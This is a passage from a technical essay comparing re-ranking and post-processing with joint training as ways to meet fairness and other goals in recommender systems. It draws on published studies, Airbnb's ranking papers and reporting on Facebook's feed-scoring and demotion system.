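A later correction can also use the features as well as the score. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2023), in *FRAPPÉ*, show that this can make it equivalent to joint training even when the base model is far from ideal. They compare two objectives:

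- joint training: prediction error + λ · unfairness
- later correction: distance from the base model + λ · unfairness

For generalized linear models, a family that includes linear and logistic regression, they proved that the two objectives differ only by a constant if the distance has the right form. The same settings therefore minimize both, for any λ and any measure of unfairness.

For example, suppose the outcomes are 1 and 3 and the model must make one prediction for both. The best prediction is 2, with an average squared error of 1. If fairness requires moving the prediction to 2.5, the squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, with an average of 1.25. The increase of 0.25 is the square of the distance moved, so keeping the error low is the same as staying close to the base model.

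In practice, the method adds a correction T to the base model's output:

corrected score = base score + T(features)

Only T needs training. For neural networks the equivalence is not exact, but in the experiments the correction and joint training reached similar trade-offs between fairness and error. When few training examples had group labels, the correction could do much better than joint training. Li, Cheng and colleagues use a similar design for recommendation, in which a small network re-ranks items by adding corrections to frozen scores.

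The equivalence requires the correction to use the same features and form as the base model. A layer that adds one fixed bonus for all small sellers is much more limited, and can match joint training only if the scores already contain the necessary information.

### Cruz and Hardt's experiment

Whether ordinary models are accurate enough for simple thresholds is an empirical question. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, trained 1,000 models on each of five large datasets from US census surveys, using 20 methods with 50 settings each. The tasks included predicting people's income, employment and health insurance coverage, and the aim was to satisfy equalized odds across four racial groups. Four methods were ordinary ones such as neural networks, and the other 16 combined ordinary models with techniques that promote fairness before or during training.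 Further tests brought the total to about 11,000 models.

Cruz and Hardt argue that two errors distorted earlier comparisons. A fairness method could seem better only because its underlying model was more accurate. It could also seem better because it left a small gap in error rates, while the post-processing method it was compared with had to remove the gap entirely.

Their solution, "unprocessing", reverses the usual correction:

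1. For each of the 1,000 models, choose group thresholds that maximize accuracy and ignore fairness. This shows how good the underlying scores are.
2. Select the one model with the highest accuracy after this step.
3. Choose new thresholds for that model at each permitted gap in error rates, from its original gap down to zero.
4. Compare the results on fresh data with all 1,000 models as originally trained.

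On every dataset, the adjusted model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. So a team with accurate scores could have reached any of these trade-offs by changing a few thresholds.

Fairness-aware training still produced the selected model on three of the five datasets. In each case, that model became the most accurate one once the new thresholds had removed its constraint. The selected model on the other two datasets was an ordinary one. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may explain why some fairness methods predict better, since one of them took about ten times as long to train as the ordinary version. Whatever the cause, a team could use joint training to get a better base model and still set the strength of the goal afterwards.

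These are also favourable conditions for post-processing. The data are tables with a known outcome for every person, and Cruz and Hardt think the best models on such data are probably close to ideal. An interaction log has no outcome for items the user never saw. The method also used each person's racial group when making decisions, which many systems can't do.

### The same argument for ranked lists

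Let p(u, i) be the true probability that user u would click on item i if shown it, given everything the platform has recorded. As in the integer programs above, x(u, i) is 1 if the user sees the item and 0 if not. If the items in a list don't affect each other's clicks, the best lists

maximize the sum of p(u, i) · x(u, i), among all lists that meet the goal

Suppose the goal depends only on who is shown where, such as reserving two slots for small sellers. The sum above also gives the expected clicks on a jointly trained model's lists, whatever scores produced them. If those lists meet the goal, they can't get more expected clicks than the solution to this problem. A re-ranker that has the true probabilities can find that solution directly.

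In the two-user example, the solution gives both slots in user 1's list to small sellers. Joint training could produce the same lists by teaching the model to score every small seller's item 0.16 too high. Both approaches then lose 0.17 clicks and differ only in whether the re-ranking layer adds the bonus or the model learns it.

The argument still holds when position affects clicks, as long as each position multiplies every item's click probability by the same known factor. It has to change if items affect each other's clicks. For example, if user 1 wants only one mug, showing two mugs with click probabilities of 0.48 and 0.40 won't bring an expected 0.88 clicks. The re-ranker then needs predictions about combinations of items, not just a separate score for each item.

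Errors in the scores have a limited effect here too. When the re-ranker chooses lists using estimated scores, the clicks it loses relative to the best lists can't exceed the sum of the score errors on the items that are in one set of lists but not the other. Its lists have an estimated total at least as high as that of the best lists, so only errors on those items can make its lists earn fewer clicks.

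### Weak models

Suppose the base model gives user 1's second small-seller item a score of 0.20 when its true click probability is 0.40. The re-ranker estimates that showing it in place of the item at 0.55 would lose 0.35 clicks. Giving the slot to user 2's small seller seems to lose only 0.18, so the re-ranker does that instead, and the true loss rises from 0.17 to 0.20.

The effect is small, but a small error is enough to cause it, since any score below 0.37 for that item would lead to the same choice. The mistake is also hard to notice because all the items the platform shows have accurate scores. Clicks therefore match the forecast, and nobody sees how user 1 would have responded to the other item.

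This error had no effect before the platform adopted its goal, because the item ranked last among user 1's candidates with or without the error. Ordinary training puts no special emphasis on predicting such an item accurately, and small sellers' items often have few clicks to learn from. Joint training can shift a limited model's accuracy towards the items whose scores now determine who gets a slot.

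In optimization research, *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares fitting a model first and optimizing decisions afterwards with fitting the model directly for good decisions. The second approach does better with enough data if no setting of the model can describe the real world, but the first does better if some setting can. Joint training therefore has its clearest advantage when the model is too simple for its task.

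But a penalty for low exposure contains no information about what user 1 likes, so it could move small sellers up in general and still show them to the wrong user. A better base model also fixes the problem, because with the correct score of 0.40 the same re-ranker finds the lists that lose only 0.17.

### Uncalibrated scores

A model can rank every user's items perfectly and still cause a re-ranker to make the wrong choice. Suppose it multiplies all of user 1's probabilities by 1.5, giving 0.90, 0.83, 0.75, 0.72 and 0.60. The order is unchanged, so NDCG doesn't reflect the error. But giving a small seller a second slot in user 1's list now appears to lose about 0.23 clicks instead of 0.15. The re-ranker therefore places a small seller in user 2's list instead, and again loses 0.20.

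This matters most when a goal covers many lists, because the re-ranker has to compare losses between users. Training rules such as Bayesian Personalized Ranking compare only items for the same user, so they don't put different users' scores on a common scale. If the goal applies to each list separately, rescaling all of one user's scores by the same factor does no harm if the re-ranker uses a quota rather than a fixed bonus.

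Rescaling the scores can fix this without retraining, but calibration on average is not enough. A model that gave every item the platform's average click rate would be calibrated on average but could not rank them.

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, identified a more useful condition for yes-or-no decisions. At each score level, the scores must be right on average within each group, among the people each competing rule would select, and where these sets overlap. They proved that adjusting such scores gives a rule about as accurate as the best fair rule among those competitors. A model can meet this condition without predicting every individual's true probability, so it is much easier to achieve than an ideal score.

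Their method also handles overlapping groups. With ten such groups, setting a separate threshold for every combination could require 1,024 of them, but the method needs only ten adjustments. A platform might use something similar for sellers who are small, local and new at once, but the proof doesn't cover ranked lists, so the platform would have to test the result.

### Missing candidates and missing group labels

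A re-ranker can't recommend items that the earlier stages left out, even if its scores are perfect, but a jointly trained final ranking model has the same limit.

Missing group labels cause a different problem. A shop normally knows which sellers are small, but it may not know a creator's ethnicity or a user's gender. The law may also forbid using such information in individual decisions. Globus-Harris and colleagues note that US consumer lenders can't consider race when deciding on a loan, although they can use demographic data to design and audit their process.

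Without the group label, a re-ranker can't apply group thresholds or bonuses directly, but it can apply a partial bonus if other features predict the group. Suppose the full bonus is μ and an item has probability q of coming from the favoured group. When the goal concerns the group's average number of slots, the best adjustment is to add μ · q to the item's score, because each slot given to the item adds q to that average. With μ = 0.16 and q = 0.75, the item's score rises by 0.12. The re-ranker then meets the target only on average, and the result depends on the accuracy of both q and the click scores.

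*Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024) gives a method of this kind for numerical predictions. It combines the base model's estimate with a predicted probability for each group, and learns the adjustment from examples without outcomes or group labels. Its guarantees are useful only if both predictions are accurate. The added correction of Ţifrea and colleagues also works without group labels once trained.

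A jointly trained model can learn to use such clues by itself. This gives it an advantage over a re-ranker that receives only click scores, but not over one that can use the same features. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which a model trained for fairness used different thresholds for different groups although it had no access to the group label. Leaving the label out of a model therefore doesn't prevent it from treating groups differently, which may matter where the law forbids such treatment.

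### Goals that depend on later behaviour

The theorem of Corbett-Davies and colleagues concerns what they call "immediate utility", which leaves out the long-term effects of decisions. Many stakeholder goals are about those effects. For example, a platform may want to give small sellers two slots because it hopes they will stay on the site.

Suppose both of user 1's small-seller items come from an established shop, while user 2's item with a 10% chance of a click comes from a new shop that will close its account unless it makes a sale soon. The re-ranker gives both slots to the established shop because this loses the fewest clicks. That may be the wrong choice for keeping sellers, but neither the click scores nor the "small seller" label contains information about which shop is likely to leave.

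Adding the two-slot goal to training would not help, since the model would learn the same incomplete goal. The platform needs to predict how exposure affects a shop's decision to stay. The model could predict this in a separate output, and a re-ranker could then give a larger bonus to the shops that exposure is most likely to keep. The effect is hard to predict because shops with a lot of exposure also differ in other ways from those with little, so the platform may need to run an experiment to measure it.

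Lists also affect the data from which the next model learns. Two slots in user 1's list bring small sellers 0.48 + 0.40 = 0.88 expected clicks, while one slot in each list brings 0.48 + 0.10 = 0.58. The first choice gives the next model more evidence that people like small sellers' items, but it provides no evidence about whether user 2 does. We can't tell from today's click probabilities which choice will be better for small sellers in a year. Joint training has an advantage here only if its objective includes those later effects, for example through a reward measured weeks after the recommendation.

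## Comparing the accuracy costs of the two approaches

In theory, a re-ranker with accurate scores can match joint training, but joint training has the better reputation. Pitoura and colleagues write that it typically gives better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy because its objective contains both, but they give no experimental results for this, and more recent experiments don't support it as a general rule. Pitoura and colleagues also warn that re-ranking can cause unpredictable losses of accuracy, and that joint training can't guarantee fair lists because it considers fairness only during training.

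### Four methods of each kind on three datasets

Li, Cheng and colleagues compared four joint training methods with four re-rankers. They used data on beauty products, films and TV from Amazon, and on beers from the review site RateBeer. They treated brands or brewers as the providers. The base model was matrix factorization, which multiplies user and item vectors. For beauty products, they also used LightGCN and SGL, two models that learn from the network of links between users and items.

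The four joint methods were Multi-FR, Ada2Fair, FairDual and SDRO, which is designed to improve recommendations for the worst-served users. The re-rankers were FairRec, TaxRank, ElasticRank and CPFair, which is by the same team as CP-FairRank. The table gives NDCG (higher is more accurate) and then the Gini index (lower is more equal) for the three strongest methods.

| Data and base model | Base model alone | SDRO (joint) | FairDual (joint) | CPFair (re-ranking) |
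|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, matrix factorization | 0.1000 / 0.7260 | 0.0935 / 0.6305 | 0.0934 / 0.6457 | 0.0932 / 0.6426 |
| Films and TV, matrix factorization | 0.1137 / 0.7727 | 0.0995 / 0.6598 | 0.0969 / 0.6519 | 0.0944 / 0.6469 |
| Beer, matrix factorization | 0.4952 / 0.9424 | 0.4152 / 0.8625 | did not finish | 0.3909 / 0.8732 |
| Beauty, LightGCN | 0.1254 / 0.7102 | 0.1012 / 0.6624 | 0.1150 / 0.6875 | 0.1111 / 0.6529 |
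| Beauty, SGL | 0.1639 / 0.6973 | 0.1225 / 0.6627 | 0.1439 / 0.6577 | 0.1344 / 0.6562 |

On beauty products, with the same data and goal, changing the base model reversed the result between CPFair, which re-ranks, and SDRO, which retrains. With matrix factorization, SDRO beat CPFair and the other six methods on both NDCG and the Gini index. With LightGCN, CPFair beat SDRO on both. The result also depended on which retraining method was compared. With matrix factorization, Ada2Fair reached the same Gini index as CPFair, 0.6426, but a lower NDCG, 0.0872, so a comparison of just those two would favor re-ranking.

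On the beer data, SDRO also beat every rival that finished running. In the other three settings, no method won on both measures, and the methods that no other method beat on both always included at least one re-ranking method and one retraining method. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the dataset. SDRO and CPFair each lost about 7% of NDCG on beauty products with matrix factorization, but on beers SDRO lost 16% and CPFair lost 21%.

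### Inequality measures that disagree

With matrix factorization on beauty products, all four joint methods lowered the Gini index but raised the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of exposure divided by its average) from 2.07 to between 2.17 and 2.34. CPFair lowered the coefficient to 1.56.

The Gini index and the coefficient of variation can move in opposite directions because the coefficient of variation gives more weight to providers with high exposure. Suppose four sellers have exposures of 0, 0, 12 and 12, and a new method changes these to 2, 2, 3 and 17. The Gini index falls from 0.50 to 0.48, but the coefficient of variation rises from 1.00 to 1.06, because the seller with the most exposure gains along with the two that had none. An operator who mainly wants to limit dominant brands might therefore prefer CPFair to SDRO.

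CPFair had a different weakness. Li, Cheng and colleagues divided brands into the top 20%, middle 60% and bottom 20% by past exposure. CPFair took the most exposure away from the top group but gave much of it to a few brands in the other two, which increased inequality within those groups.

### One result per method

The comparison reports one result per method in each experimental setting, although most of the methods can trade accuracy for fairness by changing a parameter such as λ. With matrix factorization on beauty products, FairDual's NDCG was 0.0002 higher than CPFair's, but its Gini index was also 0.003 higher, which means it was less fair. A slightly stronger fairness parameter might have put FairDual ahead on both measures or behind on both, and finding out which would require results at several parameter values.

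The researchers averaged three runs of each method but did not report how much the runs varied. They also split each user's interactions at random, so the training data could include choices made after those in the test data, whereas a live system has to predict future choices from past ones.

The researchers were also testing their own method. In all five settings, it had a higher NDCG and a lower Gini index than every rival that finished. They retuned the rivals, which makes the comparison fairer, but researchers usually know best how to get good results from their own method.

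### A small adapter on a frozen model

The method uses a small network, called an adapter, to add corrections to a frozen base model's scores. The adapter takes the user's vector and the item's vector as input, each 32 numbers long, and has only 2,113 parameters. Changing the goal requires retraining only the adapter.

Like Multi-FR, the adapter trains with a smooth approximation of sorting. It minimizes

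a · (gap between groups) + b · (gaps within groups) + λ · (1 − NDCG)

where a, b and λ are weights. Each gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when exposure matches the target and grows as it moves away. Raising a shifts exposure from the top group to the others, while raising b spreads it more evenly within each group.

In the experiments, the target gave each of the three groups a third of all exposure. The middle group has three times as many brands as either of the others, so its target exposure per brand is only a third of theirs. Even if the recommender matched the target perfectly, exposure would therefore be unequal across brands, with a Gini index of about 0.27. A platform can choose a different target.

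The adapter's NDCG was 4% to 13% below the base model's, although the abstract describes the accuracy loss as "negligible". The competing methods lost more, but the adapter's losses were still large enough for a commercial platform to notice.

An even simpler version of the adapter, with one layer and 65 parameters, can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the user and item vectors. The user's part of that sum is the same for every item and can't change the order, so this version in effect gives each item a fixed bonus or penalty. On beauty products, it lowered the Gini index from 0.7260 to 0.6585, while NDCG fell only from 0.1000 to 0.0996. It achieved about 70% of the full adapter's reduction in the Gini index with 7% of the accuracy loss, and beat Multi-FR and FairRec on both measures. An operator should therefore try fixed adjustments before a more elaborate method.

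The adapter took about as long as the joint methods to produce recommendations. CPFair and ElasticRank became much slower on larger datasets, and FairRec did not finish on the beer data.

Cofair, the method in *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026), also falls between the two approaches. After training it once, the operator can choose among several levels of fairness. Its tests cover five levels rather than one, but they measure fairness between groups of users, not providers.

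### Comparisons at equal accuracy

A better comparison sets every method to lose the same amount of accuracy and then measures fairness. *Managing Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems with Personalized Re-ranking* (Abdollahpouri, Burke and Mobasher, 2019) did this for two re-rankers and a model with a penalty in its training objective, all meant to promote less popular items. On data from the product review site Epinions, both re-rankers gave less popular items more exposure than the jointly trained model did at the same loss of NDCG, and the jointly trained model gained little from being allowed to lose more accuracy. On MovieLens, the jointly trained model was somewhat more effective.

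Li, Feng and colleagues also held accuracy roughly constant in their Steam test, and the results of the two kinds of methods overlapped. By contrast, *FairDiverse* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for such comparisons, ran each method at its default settings. Re-rankers scored higher on fairness and diversity but often lost accuracy. This may only be because the re-rankers' default settings favour fairness more strongly.

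The choice of base model can matter more than the choice of fairness method. In one test in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, re-ranking halved the NDCG of the most accurate model, from 0.038 to 0.019. Its score on the Jain index, which is 1 when all items get equal exposure, rose only from 0.02 to 0.07. A simple model that recommends items similar to a user's past choices scored 0.48 on the index without re-ranking, higher than the other three models scored with it, but its NDCG was only 0.009.

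### Choosing a winner with one number

Some researchers combine accuracy and fairness in a single score, for example by averaging them. *Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance in Recommender Systems with Pareto Frontier* (Rampisela, Ruotsalo and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can favour a model that does well on only one of the two. It proposes measuring how far each model is from the best combinations of accuracy and fairness that the test data allow.

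To find these combinations, their program

1. gives each user the items that the user actually chose in the test data, filling any gaps with rarely shown items
2. replaces the most frequently recommended item in one user's list with an item that has had little or no exposure
3. records accuracy and fairness, and repeats the replacement until exposure is as equal as possible.

The recorded pairs form a curve. The researchers choose a point on it, such as the midpoint, and rank models by their distance from that point. They compared this method with ranking by a simple average, using six datasets and 12 pairs of accuracy and fairness measures. The two methods ranked different models first in 29% of cases.

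On two datasets, the curve passed close to perfect accuracy and perfect fairness at once. A real system may not be able to match this, because the program is given users' choices in advance and a real system has to predict them. In such data, then, poor predictions cause much of the apparent conflict between the two goals. Choosing a point on the curve still requires a judgement about how much fairness matters.

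### Airbnb's distillation method

*Multi-objective Learning to Rank by Model Distillation* (Tang, He and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a large live service, search at the home-rental site Airbnb. The team's main goal is bookings, but they also want fewer cancellations, fewer rejections by hosts and long-term growth for the platform.

Airbnb's earlier model had a prediction head for each goal and combined their predictions in a weighted sum. Engineers had to choose one set of weights for training and another for the live system. Weights that suited one version of the models could work badly with the next.

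The new method uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate others:

1. Train "teacher" models to predict the outcome for each goal.
2. For every listing in a past search, combine the teachers' scores in a weighted sum, called a soft label.
3. Train a single "student" model on both the soft labels and the actual bookings.
4. Use only the student in live search.

The student's target for each listing is

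α · booking + (1 − α) · soft label

where the booking term is 1 for the listing that the guest booked and 0 for the others. The best value of α was 0.2. Suppose a search returned three listings with soft labels of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the guest booked the second. The targets are 0.40, 0.44 and 0.16. The booked listing comes first, but the student also learns that the first listing was a better choice than the third. The log alone doesn't contain this information, because it records both simply as not booked.

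Tang and colleagues derive the method from a constrained problem, which is to predict bookings as well as possible while staying close to each teacher. The Lagrangian turns each constraint into a penalty for differing from one teacher. Because the penalty they use, cross-entropy, is linear in the labels, these penalties merge into a single penalty for differing from the teachers' weighted sum. The weights, which Airbnb took from its existing system, still determine how much each goal counts.

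In tests on past searches, NDCG rose by 1.1% compared with the earlier model. In a three-week live test, bookings rose by 0.37%, with no significant change in the other goals. Response time fell by 1.6% because the live system ran only one model. However, the earlier model had also trained on all the goals, so the test doesn't compare joint training with an ordinary re-ranker.

### The same boost in scores and in labels

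A second experiment makes that comparison. Tang and colleagues wanted to show more listings with high review ratings, an objective they invented for the test to avoid revealing Airbnb's real ones. One version boosted the finished model's scores for these listings. The other boosted the listings' soft labels and trained a model on the adjusted labels. The researchers tuned both boosts until the two versions showed almost the same share of highly rated listings.

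Boosting the scores lowered NDCG by 0.5%, while boosting the labels lowered it by 0.1%. Tang and colleagues suggest that the changed labels guide training towards a solution that suits both goals. The student can also learn when a highly rated listing is a good substitute, whereas the score boost is the same for every search.

A fixed boost can re-rank listings poorly if the scores are on the wrong scale. Suppose a highly rated listing would get 20% of the bookings from one search and would displace a listing that gets 30%. In another search, the figures are 1% and 3%, so the swap loses fewer bookings. But Airbnb's scores are logarithmic, so adding a fixed amount to a listing's score multiplies its predicted share relative to the others. The highly rated listing's share must be multiplied by 1.5 to move it up in the first search and by 3 in the second, so a growing boost makes the more harmful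 swap first. A bonus added to calibrated probabilities would make the less harmful swap first.

Another possible explanation is that distillation improves the model regardless of what the labels contain. Tang and colleagues don't specify whether the baseline in this experiment was itself a distilled model. If it wasn't, the label version would have had an advantage before any boost, since distillation raised NDCG by 1.1% in the main test. The result is good evidence against adding a fixed boost to raw scores, but weaker evidence against re-ranking in general. It also comes from a simulation on past searches that tested only one strength of boost.

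### Different results from the same data

Tang and colleagues also measured how much search results changed when they retrained a model on the same data from a different random start. When the model learned from bookings alone, results differed noticeably in 77% of comparisons. With soft labels, this fell to 36%. The average relative difference between the original and retrained models' predictions fell less, from 0.407 to 0.363.

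Soft labels probably help because they give every listing a target, so fewer orderings fit the training data equally well. Given the 77%, a re-ranking bonus that an operator tuned on one version of a model may not suit the next, even if nothing else has changed.

Small differences in benchmark results can be due to chance. Haldar, Zha and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise Learning-To-Rank At Airbnb*, trained several kinds of ranking model from eight random starts each. For one of them, NDCG ranged from 0.6824 to 0.6879, a spread of 0.8%. The difference between SDRO and CPFair on beauty products with matrix factorization was only 0.3%.

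### Airbnb's 2025 ranker

Haldar and colleagues chose a simpler way to train on several goals. They gave up separate predictions for each goal and instead weighted each booking in the training data by

1 + quality of the trip

where the quality term depends on the listing's reviews. This is the reweighting of training examples that some joint methods use.

They combined it with a new model that re-ranks the top 60 listings. An ordinary ranking model scores one listing at a time, so it can't account for close substitutes. For example, if one of two identical flats in the same building is $10 cheaper, almost everyone prefers it, though the two might appeal equally when each is compared with a house elsewhere. The new model compares each listing with the other 59 and adds a correction to the first model's score. Re-ranking more than 60 listings made the search much slower and improved accuracy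 only a little.

Airbnb tested a new system live against its existing one, which used separate models for bookings and trip quality. Uncancelled bookings rose by 0.61%, and the average trip rating rose by 0.03%. The test changed both the architecture and the treatment of the goals, so we can't tell how much the weighting contributed. Airbnb has used the new system for all searches since early 2025.

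Adding a correction to the first model's score also made the results more stable. The researchers moved the edges of the search map slightly and counted how often a listing outside the top results replaced one inside. With the correction, this happened 75% less often than when the new model produced the whole score.

They also found that gains in NDCG didn't reliably predict gains in bookings, and they don't know why. An operator therefore needs a live test to find out how much a 0.5% accuracy loss in an offline test would affect the business.

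### Changing the ratings before training

Pre-processing can improve the candidates that a re-ranker receives. In the method of Mansoury and colleagues, which replaces ratings with percentiles, a rating at position j in an item's sorted list of n ratings becomes

100 · j / (n + 1)

and tied ratings all take the last position. If an item's ratings are 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 5, a 4 becomes 70. If they are 3, 4, 4, 4 and five 5s, a 4 becomes only 40. A fairly good rating therefore counts for less when an item usually gets top marks, as many popular items do.

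The effect on accuracy varied. One model's NDCG fell by 1.2% on Google reviews of local businesses, while its score for equality of exposure rose by 18%. Another model's NDCG fell by 7.6% on MovieLens, while equality rose by 76%. In many other cases, both accuracy and fairness improved.

Mansoury and colleagues then combined the method with re-ranking. On MovieLens, they converted the ratings to percentiles and used a re-ranker called FairMatch to choose ten films from each user's top 20. NDCG was 0.11, and 33.5% of all films appeared in at least one user's list. With the original ratings and each user's top 100, NDCG was 0.068 and 25.3% of films appeared. The shorter candidate list probably explains part of the gain in accuracy, because it contains fewer films that the user is unlikely to want. But a shorter candidate list normally makes exposure less equal, so the increase in the share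 of films recommended is evidence that the percentiles helped.

Another re-ranker ran in about a quarter of the time with the shorter lists. Exposure became more equal on three of the four datasets and 12% less equal on the Google data.

The method needs enough varied ratings per item. An item's percentiles are unstable if it has only two ratings, and they carry no information if all its ratings are the same. The experiments used fairly dense datasets to avoid these problems, so the method may not help new sellers with few reviews.

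### Re-ranking a jointly trained model

A platform can use joint training for one goal and re-ranking for another, but the re-ranking may undo some of what the training achieved. *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied groups defined by both users and items, such as women who like horror films. On MovieLens, an ordinary model served men and women almost equally well overall, but for women it found 52% of the children's films they would have chosen and only 41% of the horror films.

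One joint training method gives more weight to groups that the model serves badly and limits the range of the model's scores. On data from the Chinese content platform Tencent, it reduced the variation between groups by more than a third and raised NDCG, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.175 to 0.182. But limiting the range of scores gave the best accuracy when used alone, without making the groups more equal. The joint method therefore seems to have improved accuracy partly because it limits scores, not because it reweights groups. An ordinary model with the same limit would be a better baseline.

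The researchers then applied two re-rankers that equalize exposure between groups of items to the trained model's output. Exposure was at least as equal as when they re-ranked an ordinary model. Re-ranking substantially reduced the fairness between user-item groups that training had achieved, but the result was still fairer than re-ranking an ordinary model. The re-rankers moved items to meet an exposure target, without checking whether women who like horror films were still recommended them. A platform that combines the two approaches should measure every goal on the final lists, because testing only the trained model would miss this loss.

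## Setting the strength of a demotion: Facebook and YouTube

A demotion is the opposite of a bonus. The platform keeps a post or video available but cuts its score so that fewer people see it, and it has to decide how large the cut should be. Facebook and YouTube have used demotions against misinformation and other material that they didn't want to promote but chose not to remove. Much of what outsiders know about Facebook's method comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed in 2021.

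### How Facebook scored posts

Each time a user refreshed the feed, Facebook calculated a score for every post it might show and sorted the posts by score. According to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), the score combined many factors, some of which counted against a post. Many of the factors depended on how likely people were to react, and Facebook has said its software can use more than 10,000 signals to predict this.

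In January 2018 Facebook began to favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), partly because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) describes the points system that Facebook used to measure success. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text 5, and a significant comment 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. The ranking also included "downstream MSI", which raised a post's score if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it again.

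Facebook's integrity teams, which tried to limit harmful content, could have the system multiply the resulting score by a fraction, such as 0.5, if a post looked suspect. This is a simple re-ranking layer.

### Cuts that left a post at the top

The average post scored a few hundred. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts scored as high as a billion. A demotion that halves a score of a billion leaves 500 million, so the post stays at the top of the feed. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working."

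Even after a 90% demotion, a suspect post could still be one of the first things a user saw, according to an internal Facebook report from October 2019 described in Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*. This was because other parts of the ranking system amplified some posts hundreds of times. The report's author worried that the feed was becoming "an arms race", with different teams' code counteracting each other.

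Suppose a demotion multiplies a post's score s by a fraction d. The post falls below a rival with score r only if

d · s < r, or in other words d < r / s

The table shows what this means when the competing post is an ordinary one with a score of 300. The second row shows an ordinary post that the system has amplified 200 times.

| Score of the suspect post | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut | Cut needed to fall to 300 |
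|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 40 | 25% |
| 60,000 | 30,000 | 6,000 | 99.5% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 100,000,000 | 99.99997% |

It would take 22 successive halvings to bring the last post below 300. A fixed percentage cut therefore works on suspect posts that are no more popular than their rivals, but not on the most popular ones, which are the ones most people see.

A team can easily miss this if it looks at the typical demoted post. Suppose 99 suspect posts would have received 1,000 views each, and one more would have received a million. A demotion reduces the 99 posts to 200 views each but doesn't change the views of the other one. The typical post has lost 80% of its views, but total views of suspect posts have fallen by only 7%.

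Neither article reports how many suspect posts had such extreme scores, so the size of the problem at Facebook is unknown. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, told Bloomberg News that it was inaccurate to suggest Facebook encourages bad content, and that the company continued to make "significant improvements" against misinformation. The replies quoted in the two articles don't address the scores.

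### Capping, compressing and limiting position

The possible remedies can be compared on a small feed that contains a suspect post with a score of 1,000,000 and five ordinary posts with scores of 800, 600, 400, 300 and 200. The suspect post stays first whether its score is cut by 50% or 90%.

The platform could cap every score at 1,000 before it applies the demotion. The suspect post would then drop to 1,000, and halving that to 500 would put it in third place. The order matters because if the platform halved first and capped afterwards, the post would go from 500,000 to 1,000 and stay first. A cap also removes differences between legitimate posts. A friend's wedding at 50,000 and a forgettable viral clip at 900,000 would both end up at 1,000. To avoid this, the platform could cap only suspect posts.

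Facebook capped one part of its formula. To encourage people to stream live video, it had given live videos a weight of up to 600, which contributed to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several poor-quality videos. Merrill and Oremus report that Facebook limited the weight to 60 after the riot at the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. Even a weight of 60 can outweigh a 90% cut.

Compressing the scores keeps legitimate posts in the same order. If the platform replaces every score with its base-10 logarithm, the suspect post has a score of 6 and the others have scores between 2.3 and 2.9. Halving the 6 gives 3, which just keeps the post in first place, but a 60% cut gives 2.4 and puts it fifth. A post with an original score of a billion has a logarithm of 9 and would need a cut of about 72% to fall below the post that originally scored 300. The same percentage cut can therefore work for a much wider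 range of scores.

However, cutting the logarithm of a score by 60% is very severe for an ordinary post. A post with a score of 400 has a logarithm of 2.6, which the cut reduces to 1.04, equivalent to a score of 11. If the classifier flagged that post by mistake, its author would lose nearly all of their audience.

A limit on position doesn't depend on the scores, so it still works if a new base model produces scores on a different scale. For example, the platform could require that a suspect post never appear above 20th place. Under the common position weights, this would cap the post's exposure in any one feed at 23% of what first place gets. But to avoid treating a post that is 55% likely to be false like one that is 99% likely to be false, the platform would have to vary the limit with the classifier's confidence. The limit would also have little effect on users who scroll through everything.

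All these remedies require the platform to identify the suspect posts correctly. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists leaked documents that include a 2021 warning that some demotions were less accurate than they should be, partly because they relied on web addresses. Another concerns demotions that fell disproportionately on posts about Palestine. Such errors do more harm when the demotion is stronger, so a platform with a poor classifier can't solve its problem just by strengthening demotions.

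### The angry reaction

Facebook could also change the formula that gave posts their high scores. From 2017 its ranking counted each of five new emoji reactions, including "love" and "angry", as five likes. A reaction takes slightly more effort than a like, and the company took it as a sign that a post had made more of an impression. Techdirt objected in *Let Me Rewrite That For You* that the Washington Post's headline wrongly implied Facebook had singled out anger, and suggested a headline about all the new emojis.

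An angry reaction can also mean that the user dislikes the post. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, once encouraged people to use it that way, although reacting angrily made the system show more similar posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine material.

In 2018, Facebook cut the weight of each emoji reaction to four times that of a like, and in 2020 it cut the weight again to one and a half times. In September 2020, it set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to twice that of a like.

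Suppose the system expects these responses from every thousand people who see a post:

| | Likes | Angry | Love | Comments | Score with 2017 weights | Score with September 2020 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 40 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 200 | 100 |
| Post B | 60 | 0 | 10 | 2 | 170 | 140 |

The example keeps comments at 30 points. Post A comes first under the old weights and second under the new ones. Halving post A's original score would have had the same effect, but only if the system had recognized the post as suspect. The new weights don't depend on that judgement, and they work in any language and on posts that no fact-checker has seen. They also lower the most extreme scores when anger drives them.

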